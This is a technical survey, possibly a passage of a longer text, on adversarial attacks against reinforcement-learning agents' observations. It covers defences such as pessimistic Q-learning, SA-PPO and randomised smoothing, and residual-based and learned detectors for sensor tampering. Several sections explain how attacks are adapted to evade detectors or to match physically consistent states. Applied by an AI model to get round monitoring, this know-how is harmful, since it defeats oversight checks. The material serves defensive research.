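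If one in a hundred candidate positions for the car is dangerous and has a score of 1, and the rest have a score of 0, the belief in danger is 2.718/(2.718 + 99) ≈ 2.7%. The shortcut is then worth about 7.1, so the car takes it, whereas the rule that considers only the worst position would reject it. As long as the scores stay between 0 and 1, no position can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the belief stays fairly close to an even average over the candidates. It also doesn't reflect how often the car is in each position, because the method samples the candidates evenly from the permitted range.

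Belaire and colleagues compared A3B with WocaR, which uses an estimate of the worst-case value during training, and with ordinary PPO. The attack in the table, PA-AD, uses a trained adversary that plans ahead.

| Robot | PPO, normal / attacked | WocaR, normal / attacked | A3B, normal / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 / −388 | 5,220 / 4,148 | 5,538 / 4,478 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 / 427 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,341 / 4,931 |
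| Hopper | 4,128 / 167 | 3,136 / 2,387 | 3,766 / 2,580 |
| Ant | 5,620 / −121 | 5,421 / 2,779 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

WocaR's normal return was 4% to 24% below PPO's. A3B did better than WocaR on all four robots, both with and without the attack. CARRL, a simpler worst-case method, lost more in Atari games. Without an attack, it scored 13 in Pong, while an ordinary agent scored the maximum of 21. These results are evidence that particular training methods are too cautious. They do not show how well an exact worst-case policy would have done, because WocaR and CARRL only approximate one.

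Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that robustness need not reduce normal performance. They consider tasks in which every observation the adversary is allowed to present has the same optimal action as the true state. The ordinary optimal policy then takes the right action whatever the adversary does, so it is also the best policy under attack. They argue that exceptions are rare in complex tasks because they occur only in states near a boundary where the optimal action changes.

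This describes faint noise in Pong well, since such noise leaves the ball where it is. It does not apply to the three-state task or to the shortcut with a budget of 1.5 metres. Even if such states are rare among all possible states, an agent may spend much of its time in them, or an adversary may steer it there.

A more recent method tries to reduce the cost of caution by separating how the agent behaves during training from what it learns. Venkatesh and colleagues started from an earlier method, belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning by Sun and Zheng, which keeps a set M of all the states consistent with the agent's history. It chooses the action whose lowest value over this set is highest:

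action = argmaxₐ min over s in M of Q(s,a).

After each reading, the agent rules out the states from which the adversary could not have produced that reading. It then replaces each remaining state with the states that the agent's next action could lead to from there.

Q-learning moves each of the agent's value estimates towards a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Sun and Zheng's method uses the pessimistic rule both in this target and when choosing actions. Venkatesh and colleagues instead propose pessimistic-behaviour, greedy-target Q-learning (PB-GT), which uses the rule only to choose actions during training. It learns from the ordinary target, and after training it takes the action with the highest value for the current reading.

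They tested both sets of learned values with both ways of choosing actions, on a grid of 25 cells with a reward and a bomb. The adversary could report any neighbouring cell. The last column of the table shows each agent's lowest return in 22 tests, 21 with trained adversaries and one with no adversary, averaged over 500 agents.

| Learned values | Choice of action in use | Median return, no adversary | Average of lowest returns |
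|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Highest value | 7.4 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Worst case | −788 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Highest value | 7.1 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Highest value | 7.4 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst case | −828 | −848 |

PB-GT avoided the drawbacks of caution but lost nearly all the protection. Most of the protection came from considering the worst case while the agent was in use, regardless of which values it had learned.

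On this grid, that caution left the fully pessimistic agent wandering until the 1,000-step limit in 70% of episodes with no adversary. Its readings were correct, but it still allowed for false ones, so it usually had three or four possible positions to consider, and the worst of them often ruled out moving towards the reward. Of the 22 tests, the one without an adversary gave the lowest return for 268 of the 500 agents.

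Caution lowered the score much less in the other two tasks. In the continuous version of the grid, the pessimistic agent averaged 3.7 without an adversary, compared with 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning. Under the search attack that reduced the ordinary agent to −20.8, it earned 2.0. The pessimistic agent needed its memory of earlier readings to do this well. An agent that considered every position within the budget of the latest reading, but ignored earlier ones, earned −0.6 without an adversary and −26.0 under attack. In CartPole, the pessimistic agent kept the maximum score of 500 without an adversary, but each decision took 34 times as long to compute. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that caution lowered the score so much on the small grid because an error of one cell is large on a map five cells wide, but they did not test a larger grid.

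Venkatesh and colleagues also applied the worst-case rule to ordinary CartPole agents. The agents then scored 500 under both the random noise and the search attack that had cut their averages to about 300. The agents needed no retraining, so an agent could switch between the two rules during use. The researchers suggest using the worst-case rule only when many states remain possible or the best actions have similar values, but have not yet tried this.

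### The same choice in control theory

Control engineers faced a similar choice long before deep reinforcement learning. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, developed around 1960, assumes a linear system with Gaussian noise and minimises an average cost made up of squared deviations and squared control effort. The solution is to estimate the state with a Kalman filter and then act as if the estimate were exact. This shortcut is correct only because the cost is quadratic and the dynamics are linear. It doesn't work for the car beside the wall, because the car's best action depends on how uncertain its position is.

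In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle showed that an LQG controller can be optimal on average and still become unstable after a tiny error in the assumed model. Partly in response to such weaknesses, engineers developed H-infinity control in the 1980s. It assigns no probabilities to the disturbances, which can include measurement errors. Instead, it guarantees that

total cost ≤ c² × total squared size of the disturbances

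for every possible sequence of disturbances, starting from rest. The smallest achievable c gives the strongest guarantee. In effect, the controller plays against an adversary who has to pay for each disturbance, whereas the adversary in an SA-MDP can use its full budget at every step at no cost.

The designer of an H-infinity controller can choose a c above the smallest possible value. As c grows, the standard H-infinity controller approaches the LQG one, so the choice of c alone determines how much average performance is given up for protection against the worst case.

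## Training against one kind of noise and its effect on the other

An H-infinity controller has a calculated guarantee, but designers of neural-network agents more often rely on training with faulty observations, and they have to choose the faults in advance. Random errors are quick to generate, while computed attacks are harsher and take longer. In experiments, training with either kind gives some protection against the other, but the protection is often narrow, and training under attack can leave an agent unable to do its task.

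### From random noise to attacks

Kos and Song trained a Pong agent on normal frames until it played almost perfectly, then continued its training with either random noise or noise from the single-step FGSM attack in every frame. Once the agent played well again, they stopped its training and attacked it with FGSM.

Training on enough noise of either kind made the agents resistant to some strengths of FGSM, and FGSM noise may have worked better. Agents trained on one strength of FGSM also resisted attacks several times stronger or weaker.

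The tests covered one game and one weak attack. Kos and Song thought that slower attacks, which search for the smallest harmful change, might still succeed. They also published no results on whether training against FGSM protects an agent from random noise.

It is unclear how the random noise gave any protection. In one test, the training noise was at most 0.1 per pixel and the attack was 0.005. If all 1,764 pixels have equal weight, the attack shifts the agent's decision about seven times as far as the noise typically does, ignoring the overall brightening the noise also causes. An agent that resists the attack may therefore have learned more than how to withstand the shifts it met in training, or a single gradient step may no longer find the harmful direction.

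A map of the agent's choices around one frame supports the second explanation. Kos and Song altered the frame by varying amounts in the direction of the attack and in a random perpendicular direction, and recorded the most common of seven sampled actions at each point. The ordinary agent's map was a patchwork of different actions. After training with either kind of noise, the patches seemed even smaller, so small changes to the frame could probably still harm the agent. Some of the patchwork may be due to chance, because the agent samples its actions and each point had only seven samples.

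Sun and colleagues compared training methods under both kinds of noise. An ordinary DQN learns the expected return of each action. Distributional methods learn how likely different returns are. C51 divides the possible returns into bins and learns a probability for each, while QR-DQN learns the distribution's quantiles.

Sun and colleagues argue that distributional methods should cope better because a noisy observation has a limited effect on their training. An ordinary agent adjusts its estimate in proportion to its error. For a linear estimate w·x with target U, the gradient with respect to the input x has size

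|U − w·x| × ‖w‖,

which has no upper limit if the noise in x has none. C51 compares two sets of probabilities instead. If the weights for each of its k bins have a length of at most l, the gradient cannot exceed kl, however large the noise. In fact it cannot exceed 2l, because the differences between two sets of probabilities add up to at most 2.

In the experiments, the noise was present throughout training. The table gives each agent's final return as a percentage of its return after training without noise.

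| Task and noise | DQN | QR-DQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, random, standard deviation 0.1 | 29% | 43% | 47% |
| CartPole, adversarial, budget 0.1 | 19% | 25% | 71% |
| Breakout, random, standard deviation 0.05 | about 0% | 73% | 89% |
| Breakout, adversarial, budget 0.001 | about 0% | 133% | 6% |

The distributional agents did better than DQN in every row, but their ranking changed with the kind of noise. In Breakout, C51 was the best method under random noise but almost useless under attack. QR-DQN scored higher under attack than it did without noise. The Breakout figures come from only three runs each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Each agent also faced the same kind of noise in testing as in training, so the experiment did not test whether protection against one kind carries over to the other. It does show that the best training method under random noise may not be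 the best under attack.

### A guarantee from added noise

Random noise gives much firmer protection when the agent adds it on purpose during operation. Randomised smoothing adds a new Gaussian error Δ, with standard deviation σ, to every observation just before the policy receives it:

π̃(s) = π(s + Δ)

Suppose an adversary has already shifted the observation by δ. The policy now receives a value from a bell curve centred on s + δ instead of s. If the shift is small compared with σ, the two curves overlap almost completely, and most values are about equally likely with or without the attack. The total variation distance between the curves is

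2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1,

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the shift and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Nothing that the policy or the environment does afterwards can make the outcomes differ by more than this.

For example, returns in CartPole lie between 0 and 500. If σ is 0.2 and the adversary's budget is 0.1, the distance is at most 0.197, so the attack can lower the average return by at most 0.197 × 500 = 99. A smoothed agent that averages 450 with only its own noise will average at least 351 under attack. With a budget of 0.4, the guarantee falls to 109.

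A sharper bound applies to outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a safe landing. If the smoothed agent succeeds with probability p without an attack, it succeeds under attack with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

With p = 99% and a budget ε of half a standard deviation, this probability is 96.6%. It falls to 50% when ε = σΦ⁻¹(p). Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat decision boundary gives the same distance, but only as an estimate for a network without added noise.

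An agent makes many decisions, and an adversary can base each change to the observations on what has happened so far. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes earlier work on this problem. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2021 that the bound is no worse for an adaptive adversary than for one that uses its whole budget on a single number in the first observation, so the formula for one observation covers an episode of any length. CROP, a 2022 method by Wu and colleagues, can also guarantee individual actions. It averages the agent's action scores over the added noise and calculates how large a change would be needed before the second-best action could overtake the best.

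The budget in the whole-episode guarantee limits the Euclidean length of all the changes in an episode combined, so it is much stricter than a budget per reading. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the adversary could change each of the hopper's 11 sensor values by 0.075 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, these changes can reach a combined length of 0.075 × √11,000 ≈ 7.9. Li and colleagues calculated guarantees for budgets of up to 1 in their own tasks, which would cover only weaker attacks or attacks on a few steps.

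Whether noise protects the agent also depends on when it is added. The agent adds its own noise after the adversary has acted, so the adversary cannot know what that noise will be. Natural sensor noise gives the same protection only if it also comes after the attack, as when someone alters the scene in front of a camera. An adversary who controls the cable between sensor and computer receives the noisy reading and can cancel or exploit the error.

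Smoothing lowers the agent's performance because it makes the observations worse. Ford and colleagues found that an image classifier trained and tested on clean images was 95% accurate. When it was trained and tested with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15, it was 99.9% accurate on the training images but only 77.5% accurate on new ones. More noise allows a larger budget, but the guarantee then starts from lower performance.

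Li and colleagues looked for training methods that raise the guaranteed return. They trained agents to avoid risk by maximising

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)] ≈ E[X] + (β/2) Var[X],

where X is the return and β is negative. With β = −0.5, a return with a variance of 4 counts as about 1 less than its average.

In Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance task, risk-averse agents generally had higher guaranteed returns than agents trained to maximize average return, especially with large budgets. They did so even when the guarantee was for average return. In Lunar Lander, the guarantee improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but worsened at −0.8, where the agent was too cautious.

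In the maintenance task, a machine wears out from condition 0 to condition 9, when it fails. A repair costs 2 before failure and 5 after. If the agent waits for a reading of 8, an adversary who lowers each reading by 1 can delay the repair until the machine fails. A risk-averse agent repairs at a lower reading, so it still has time for the cheaper repair under the same attack.

The form of the bound also explains the result. At large budgets, the guaranteed return depends mostly on the agent's rare bad episodes, because the calculation allows for an adversary that makes them common. Risk-averse training makes those episodes rarer or less bad. For the same reason, guarantees at large budgets can be very weak. In Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05, so a budget of 0.2 is four standard deviations. At that budget, an outcome that occurs in 99% of episodes without an attack would be guaranteed in only about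 5% of episodes under attack.

### Why training under attack can fail

The most direct way to protect an agent against attacks is to attack it during training. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots, using a critic attack in half or all of the training steps. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training and of SA-PPO, a method they developed. Each cell shows the return without noise, with random noise and under the strongest attack.

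| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 2,915 / 734 | 4,620 / 4,480 / 914 | 5,271 / 5,648 / 884 |
| Attacks in half the steps | 174 / 141 / 42 | −11 / −11 / −12 | 234 / 240 / 98 |
| Attacks in all steps | 6 / 6 / 4 | −113 / −111 / −115 | 141 / 142 / 113 |
| SA-PPO | 3,523 / 3,080 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 4,895 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,614 / 6,074 |

The attacked agents never learned to move properly, so they had no skill for either kind of noise to degrade. An image classifier can learn from attacked pictures because each one comes with the correct label regardless of how the classifier performs, but an agent has to discover good actions through its own behaviour. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if an attack is too strong, the agent cannot solve the task and loses the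 reward signal it needs to improve. For example, a robot that falls after a few steps never reaches the states in which it could learn to walk.

An attack that barely affects a trained agent can still make training fail. The critic attack reduced the ordinary walker's return by less than 1%, but a robot trained under it could not walk.

A later experiment, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, shows that the collapse is avoidable. A hopper trained under critic attacks earned 2,755 without noise, far more than the earlier 174. But under the strongest attack it earned 291, compared with 636 for an ordinary agent. The training also made the two-legged walker more vulnerable, while the other two robots gained some protection. Training against a weak attack may not prepare agents for a strong one, even when they learn the task.

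Atari agents had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent to play Pong with attacks in half the frames. It scored 10 without an attack, while an ordinary agent scored the maximum of 21. Both scored the minimum of −21 under attack.

### Penalising changes in the action

SA-PPO avoids the collapse because the robot acts on correct readings throughout training. For each state s that it visits, the program separately searches B(s) for the reading ŝ that would change the action most. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

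½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The term being maximised is the weighted change in the average action μ, which the maximal action difference attack also maximises. An adjustable weight balances the penalty against the reward. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5 justifies the penalty by bounding the lost value in terms of the change in action probabilities.

The search can take gradient steps with some random noise, but this may miss the worst reading. Another method, convex relaxation, replaces the network's nonlinear functions with simpler bounds and calculates an upper bound on how much the output can change. Reducing this upper bound also limits the change for readings that no search has found. The SA-PPO figures in the table come from the gradient method.

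For a DQN, the penalty concerns the lead of the best action, a*. It is the larger of −c and

max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)],

where c is a small positive number. Training therefore increases the lead of a* until it is at least c for every permitted observation. After that, the penalty stays constant and has no further effect.

On Atari, with an attack budget of one brightness level, this training worked very well. The Pong agent scored 21 both with and without the attack that had reduced the ordinary agent to −21. In BankHeist, the agent with the convex penalty scored 1,235 without an attack and 1,232 with one, while the ordinary agent fell from 1,308 to 56. In Freeway, protection lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30, but the protected agent also scored 30 under attack, while the ordinary agent scored 0.

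Convex relaxation can also prove that no attack within the budget changes an action. The proof covered every action in Pong and Freeway and 98.4% of those in BankHeist, but only 47.5% in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent still lost no points under attack, so a missing proof does not mean an attack will succeed.

The later work on learned adversaries shows how far the protection carries over to random noise. It tested both kinds of agent on four robots, keeping each random error within the size limit set for the attack.

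| Robot | Ordinary PPO: no noise / random noise | SA-PPO: no noise / random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 2,101 | 3,705 / 2,710 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 3,007 | 4,487 / 4,867 |
| Ant | 5,687 / 5,261 | 4,292 / 4,986 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / 5,486 | 3,632 / 3,619 |

Random noise lowered the return of all four ordinary agents by at least 7%, but among the SA-PPO agents only the hopper lost more than 1%. Still, the SA-PPO agents had higher returns under random noise on only two of the four robots, because the penalty had made the other two slower even without noise. An engineer who expects only mild random error might therefore prefer the ordinary HalfCheetah agent, whose return under random noise was about 50% higher than the SA-PPO agent's.

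These figures are rough. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier test with the same budget, random noise reduced the ordinary hopper's return by 8%, compared with 34% here.

### Training with an adversary that learns

The penalty makes actions less sensitive to the readings but does not teach the agent to recover from a wrong one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* therefore trains an agent and an adversary in turns, first updating the agent while the adversary stays fixed, then updating the adversary, and repeating until training ends. Because the adversary also starts untrained, its early attacks are probably weak enough for the agent to learn the task.

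The agent has to learn from the altered readings it acted on. Training it on the true states, which is possible in a simulator, gave worse results. The best agents also had an LSTM, a network with memory, trained on sequences of up to 100 steps.

The combination of memory, learned adversary and action penalty gave the highest return under attack on all four robots. On some of them, it also lost little return in normal use. On the four-legged Ant, it earned 5,359 without noise, compared with 5,687 for ordinary PPO and 4,292 for SA-PPO. On HalfCheetah, it earned 6,157, compared with 7,117 for ordinary PPO and 3,632 for SA-PPO.

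The published results for these agents do not list random noise separately, but they give the lowest return from six types of disturbance, including random noise. The return under random noise was therefore at least that high. For HalfCheetah, the lowest return averaged 4,806, compared with 3,619 for SA-PPO. Each figure comes from the agent with median robustness out of 21, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the difference.

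### Attacks that leave the task solvable

A fixed attack budget can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. In an open field, an agent may be able to recover from almost any false reading. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge, where an attack that removes all useful information makes crossing virtually impossible, and further training will not help.

Their reward-preserving attacks adjust the strength to the situation. An attack is allowed only if the best policy against it can still earn

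Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst),

where Q_normal is the best achievable value without an attack, Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest permitted attack, and α lies between 0 and 1. If these values are 10 and 0 at the start of the bridge and α is 0.7, the attack must leave the agent some way to earn 7. During training, a second network estimates the return that remains achievable at each attack strength, and the program uses this estimate to set the strength for each state.

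α also affects which routes the agent learns to take. A safer route becomes preferable roughly when its advantage in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage in normal conditions. Suppose that in normal conditions a detour earns 6 and the bridge earns 10, a disadvantage of 4 for the detour. The detour is then preferable if its worst-case advantage is more than about 1.7 when α = 0.3, or about 9.3 when α = 0.7.

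In a small grid, an agent using standard worst-case planning became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while an agent that planned against reward-preserving attacks with α = 0.3 reached the goal. The attacks in this example changed the agent's movements instead of its readings, but the method can use either kind.

With intermediate values of α, Schott and colleagues' neural-network agents kept their normal performance and withstood a wide range of attack strengths. They did better than agents trained at one fixed strength or at randomly chosen strengths. The result addresses the problem of collapse, but it is weaker evidence about natural error, because errors such as those from a bumped camera differ from attacks in kind as well as in strength.

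### Two findings that seem to conflict

Ford and colleagues concluded that training image classifiers on attacks also helps against random noise, and that training on random noise helps against attacks, though less. Korkmaz concluded that adversarial training makes Atari agents less robust to natural changes than ordinary training does. The detailed results of the two papers differ less than these conclusions suggest.

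Ford and colleagues tested classifiers on small colour photographs with many kinds of error. The table gives some of their accuracies, averaged over five levels of severity. The Gaussian training noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.1.

| Error in the test images | Ordinary training | Training on attacks | Training on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
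| Black and white pixels | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Lower contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Training on attacks and training on Gaussian noise both helped a lot with errors that vary from pixel to pixel, but did harm when the whole picture changed together, as with fog or changes in contrast. At the most severe contrast level, accuracy was 86% with ordinary training, 55% with training on attacks, and 19% with training on Gaussian noise.

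Korkmaz tested agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty and with RADIAL, which calculates upper and lower limits for each action's score and penalises overlap between different actions' ranges. Brightening every pixel by between 3.1 and 20 levels reduced these agents to the lowest possible score but barely affected ordinary agents. This agrees with Ford and colleagues' results for changes to the whole picture, though the effect was far larger in Korkmaz's tests.

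The blur results differ from the rest, but they do not show that adversarial training generally makes agents tolerant of blur. In BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary agent, which lost nearly all its points, and 0.003 on the agent with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. One explanation is that an agent trained to ignore faint pixel-level changes relies less on fine detail, so it loses little when blur removes that detail. But blur had an impact of 0.985 on RADIAL's agent in the same game, and in Pong the impacts were 1.0 for the ordinary agent, 0.805 with the penalty and 0.901 with RADIAL.

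All three agents lost nearly all their performance under the other changes in this comparison, such as rotation and shifts. Korkmaz used the settings that had already made the ordinary agents fail, so these tests could hardly have shown the protected agents doing worse. The evidence that the protected agents are more fragile comes from the separate tests that varied the strength of each change.

Korkmaz explains the fragility in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Computed attacks mostly add fine, high-frequency detail, while a brightness change affects low frequencies. Training an agent against changes in one frequency range may make it more vulnerable to changes in another. Korkmaz measured the frequencies of the different changes but did not test the explanation directly by training agents against separate frequency bands.

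The size of the changes matters too. Zhang and colleagues' Atari penalty covers any change of up to one brightness level per pixel, including a uniform one. A shift of 3.1 levels is about three times that limit, so an agent can have a valid guarantee within the limit and still fail the brightness test.

The earlier linear example shows how training could reduce one weakness and create another. If brightening favours "up" for half of the pixels and "down" for the rest, an adversary must shift each pixel by 0.7 brightness levels to change the action, while brightening the whole picture has no effect. Now suppose training cuts the total weight to a tenth, but 80% of what remains favours "down" when pixels brighten. The adversary now needs 7.2 levels, about ten times as many, but brightening the whole picture by 12 levels also changes the action. This can happen because the penalty restricts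 the sum of the weights' sizes, whereas the effect of brightening depends on how well the positive and negative weights cancel.

The benefit of training on noise can be equally narrow. Ford and colleagues trained a network on large photographs with Gaussian noise, and it correctly classified 57% of images with the heaviest noise in their test. It correctly classified only 10% of images in a published set with the same noise that were stored as compressed JPEGs, although the compressed and uncompressed versions are hard for a person to tell apart. A camera that compresses its images could therefore undo much of the benefit of such training.

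Random noise is still useful for checking a proposed defence, because testing against it is much easier than testing against every possible attack. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences for image classifiers that had appeared to work only because they hid the gradient from the attacker. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing them in noise would have raised doubts earlier.

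The test can also be misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits trained on attacks resisted small changes but was only 78% accurate in Gaussian noise, while an ordinary classifier was 97% accurate. The attack-trained classifier had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either black (0) or white (1). If the threshold is 0.5, an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot turn a black pixel white, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 turns about 5% of black pixels white.

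## Telling sensor faults from tampering during operation

Training can't cover every possible error, so many systems also check their readings during operation. An operator can tell from the readings alone that they disagree with each other or with a model of the system, but can rarely tell why.

### The residual test

The standard check requires more readings than unknowns. Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, give the example of a pendulum whose sensors report both the sine and the cosine of its angle. The squares of these readings must add up to 1, so a program can usually detect when one reading is wrong.

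Power-grid operators use the same principle when they estimate the voltages across a network. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *PowerFDNet*, describe the test they use, which has five steps:

1. **Estimate the state.** Find the state x̂ that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors.
2. **Predict the readings.** Calculate what each sensor should read if x̂ is correct.
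3. **Scale the differences.** Subtract each prediction from the actual reading to get the residual, and divide it by σ, the standard deviation of that sensor's normal noise.
4. **Add the squares.** The sum is J = Σ (residual/σ)².
5. **Compare J with a threshold.** If the noise is Gaussian and the sensors work normally, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns. The operator chooses a false-alarm probability, such as 1%, and sets the threshold at the value that J exceeds that often by chance.

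Suppose three sensors measure the same distance, which is actually 10 metres, each with a σ of 1 metre. The best estimate is their average. There are three readings and one unknown, so J has two degrees of freedom, and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 9.2.

| Situation | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10.3 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
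| C reads 6 m too far | 10.3 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 12.1 | 28.0 |
| B and C read 6 m too far | 10.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 22.0 |
| All three read 6 m too far | 16.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 0.4 |

In the second row, J is far above the threshold. To find the faulty sensor, the operator can divide each residual by its expected standard deviation, here 0.82 metres. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) describes a common version of this test, which compares the largest result with a threshold of about 3. The result for sensor C is 5.3. The result for sensor B is also slightly over 3, but only because C has pulled the average away from it. The operator should therefore remove only C and repeat the test. J then falls to 0.2, below the threshold of 6.6 for one degree of freedom, which shows that A and B agree.

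With only two sensors, the test can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With one sensor, the estimate always matches the reading exactly, so the test cannot detect an error.

Small faults often go undetected. If one of the three sensors reads 3 metres too far, a single set of readings triggers the alarm about 35% of the time, compared with 98% if it reads 6 metres too far.

A Kalman filter's check of each reading against its prediction is the same kind of test, with the prediction supplying the missing redundancy.

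### Errors that fit the model

In the last row of the table, every sensor is 6 metres off, but J is the same as with no fault because the readings are what working sensors would report at a distance of 16 metres. The test therefore cannot detect a bias that all the sensors share, perhaps from the same calibration mistake. The third row is arguably worse, because the test identifies A, the only correct sensor, as faulty. If the operator removes A, B and C pass the test even though both are wrong.

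A coordinated false-data attack on a power grid can escape detection for the same reason. If the altered measurements together match another possible state of the grid, the residuals do not grow. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) argues that this limit applies to any method that uses residuals or reconstruction errors to judge whether measurements are consistent, not just the chi-square test.

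Independent faults rarely match by chance. If all three distance sensors failed separately, with errors spread evenly between −50 and 50 metres, they would pass the test only about 0.5% of the time. So a passed test is good evidence against large independent faults, but not against a shared bias or a coordinated attack. An alarm suggests a fault or a careless attacker, since a well-informed attacker would try to avoid triggering one.

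Operators can make coordinated changes harder by securing some measurements. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2018) studies a standard test grid with 17 measurements and 13 unknowns. Securing 13 well-chosen measurements rules out every undetectable attack, because those 13 are enough to determine the state. If the attacker can alter at most two measurements, securing three is enough.

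### Checking both ends of the link

Few methods try to tell faults from attacks directly. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses two detectors to do this. The first, at the controller, checks whether the readings that arrive fit the commands the controller has sent. The second, at the machine, checks whether the commands that arrive fit the readings the machine has sent.

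In the car example, suppose the GPS receiver reports that the car is 3 metres short of the wall's end. A monitor next to the steering motor gets this reading directly from the receiver and has a copy of the policy, which maps the reading to a command to drive on. If a command to turn arrives instead, either the reading must have changed on its way to the controller or the command must have changed on its way to the motor. If the receiver is faulty and reports 1 metre past the end, the controller and the monitor get the same wrong reading. The command matches that reading, so only the controller's detector can detect the fault, by comparing the reading with the car's expected movement.

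Xue and colleagues proved that, in linear control systems, their method can separate faults from attacks on the link, and they tested it in simulation. A neural-network agent would need a second copy of its network at the machine. The method also cannot identify tampering that affects the reading before it leaves the sensor, such as a false satellite signal or a sticker on a road sign. Both ends receive the same error, so it looks like a fault.

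### Detectors for learned agents

No simple equation links the thousands of pixel values in an agent's image observations, so researchers look for other signs of tampering. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, describe a detector that changes the image slightly along the gradient, measures how confident the agent's network remains in its preferred action, and compares the result with a straight-line prediction. The difference shows how sharply the network's response curves around that image. This curvature tends to differ between normal and attacked frames.

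The detector was set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal frames. The table shows the share of attacked frames it detected in seven Atari games. In the last column, the adversary knew of the detector and adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to avoid it.

| Game | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 99.7% | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| RoadRunner | 100% | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 100% | 94.5% | 44.5% |
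| Seaquest | 99.5% | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 99.4% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 100% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Robotank | 99.9% | 71.3% | 65.7% |

The adapted attack lost at most 10% of its effect on the agent. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that hiding the attack better made it less effective, so the detector still limits what an informed adversary can do. An older detector they tested did much worse, and its detection rate fell to about 1% against another adapted attack, no better than its false-alarm rate.

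A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a system that runs continuously. An agent that makes ten decisions a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If one frame in 10,000 is attacked and the detector finds 85% of attacked frames, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. An operator would have to wait for several alarms close together before acting.

Other detectors check how observations change over time. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues used a detector called PEDM, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. They added up its prediction errors over time and set the false-alarm rate to 3%. In four simulated control tasks, the detector found standard attacks almost every time, but it rarely found attacks designed to keep the observations statistically normal. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks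 had similar results.

Some attacks leave the joint probabilities of the agent's observations and actions exactly as they would be without an attack, so no test based on those observations and actions can do better than guessing. Keeping these probabilities unchanged can limit the harm an attack does. In a one-step example, the agent earns 1 without an attack, 0 under an unrestricted attack and 1/6 under an undetectable one.

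New and adapted attacks remain a problem in more recent work. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two existing detectors had low detection rates against its attack in three Atari games. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) trains the detector against an attacker that also learns. The attacker falsifies traffic data to lengthen journeys, and the detector loses reward for long journeys and for false alarms. Such training prepares a detector for attackers that adapt, but only for the kinds it meets during training.

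### The same alarm for different causes

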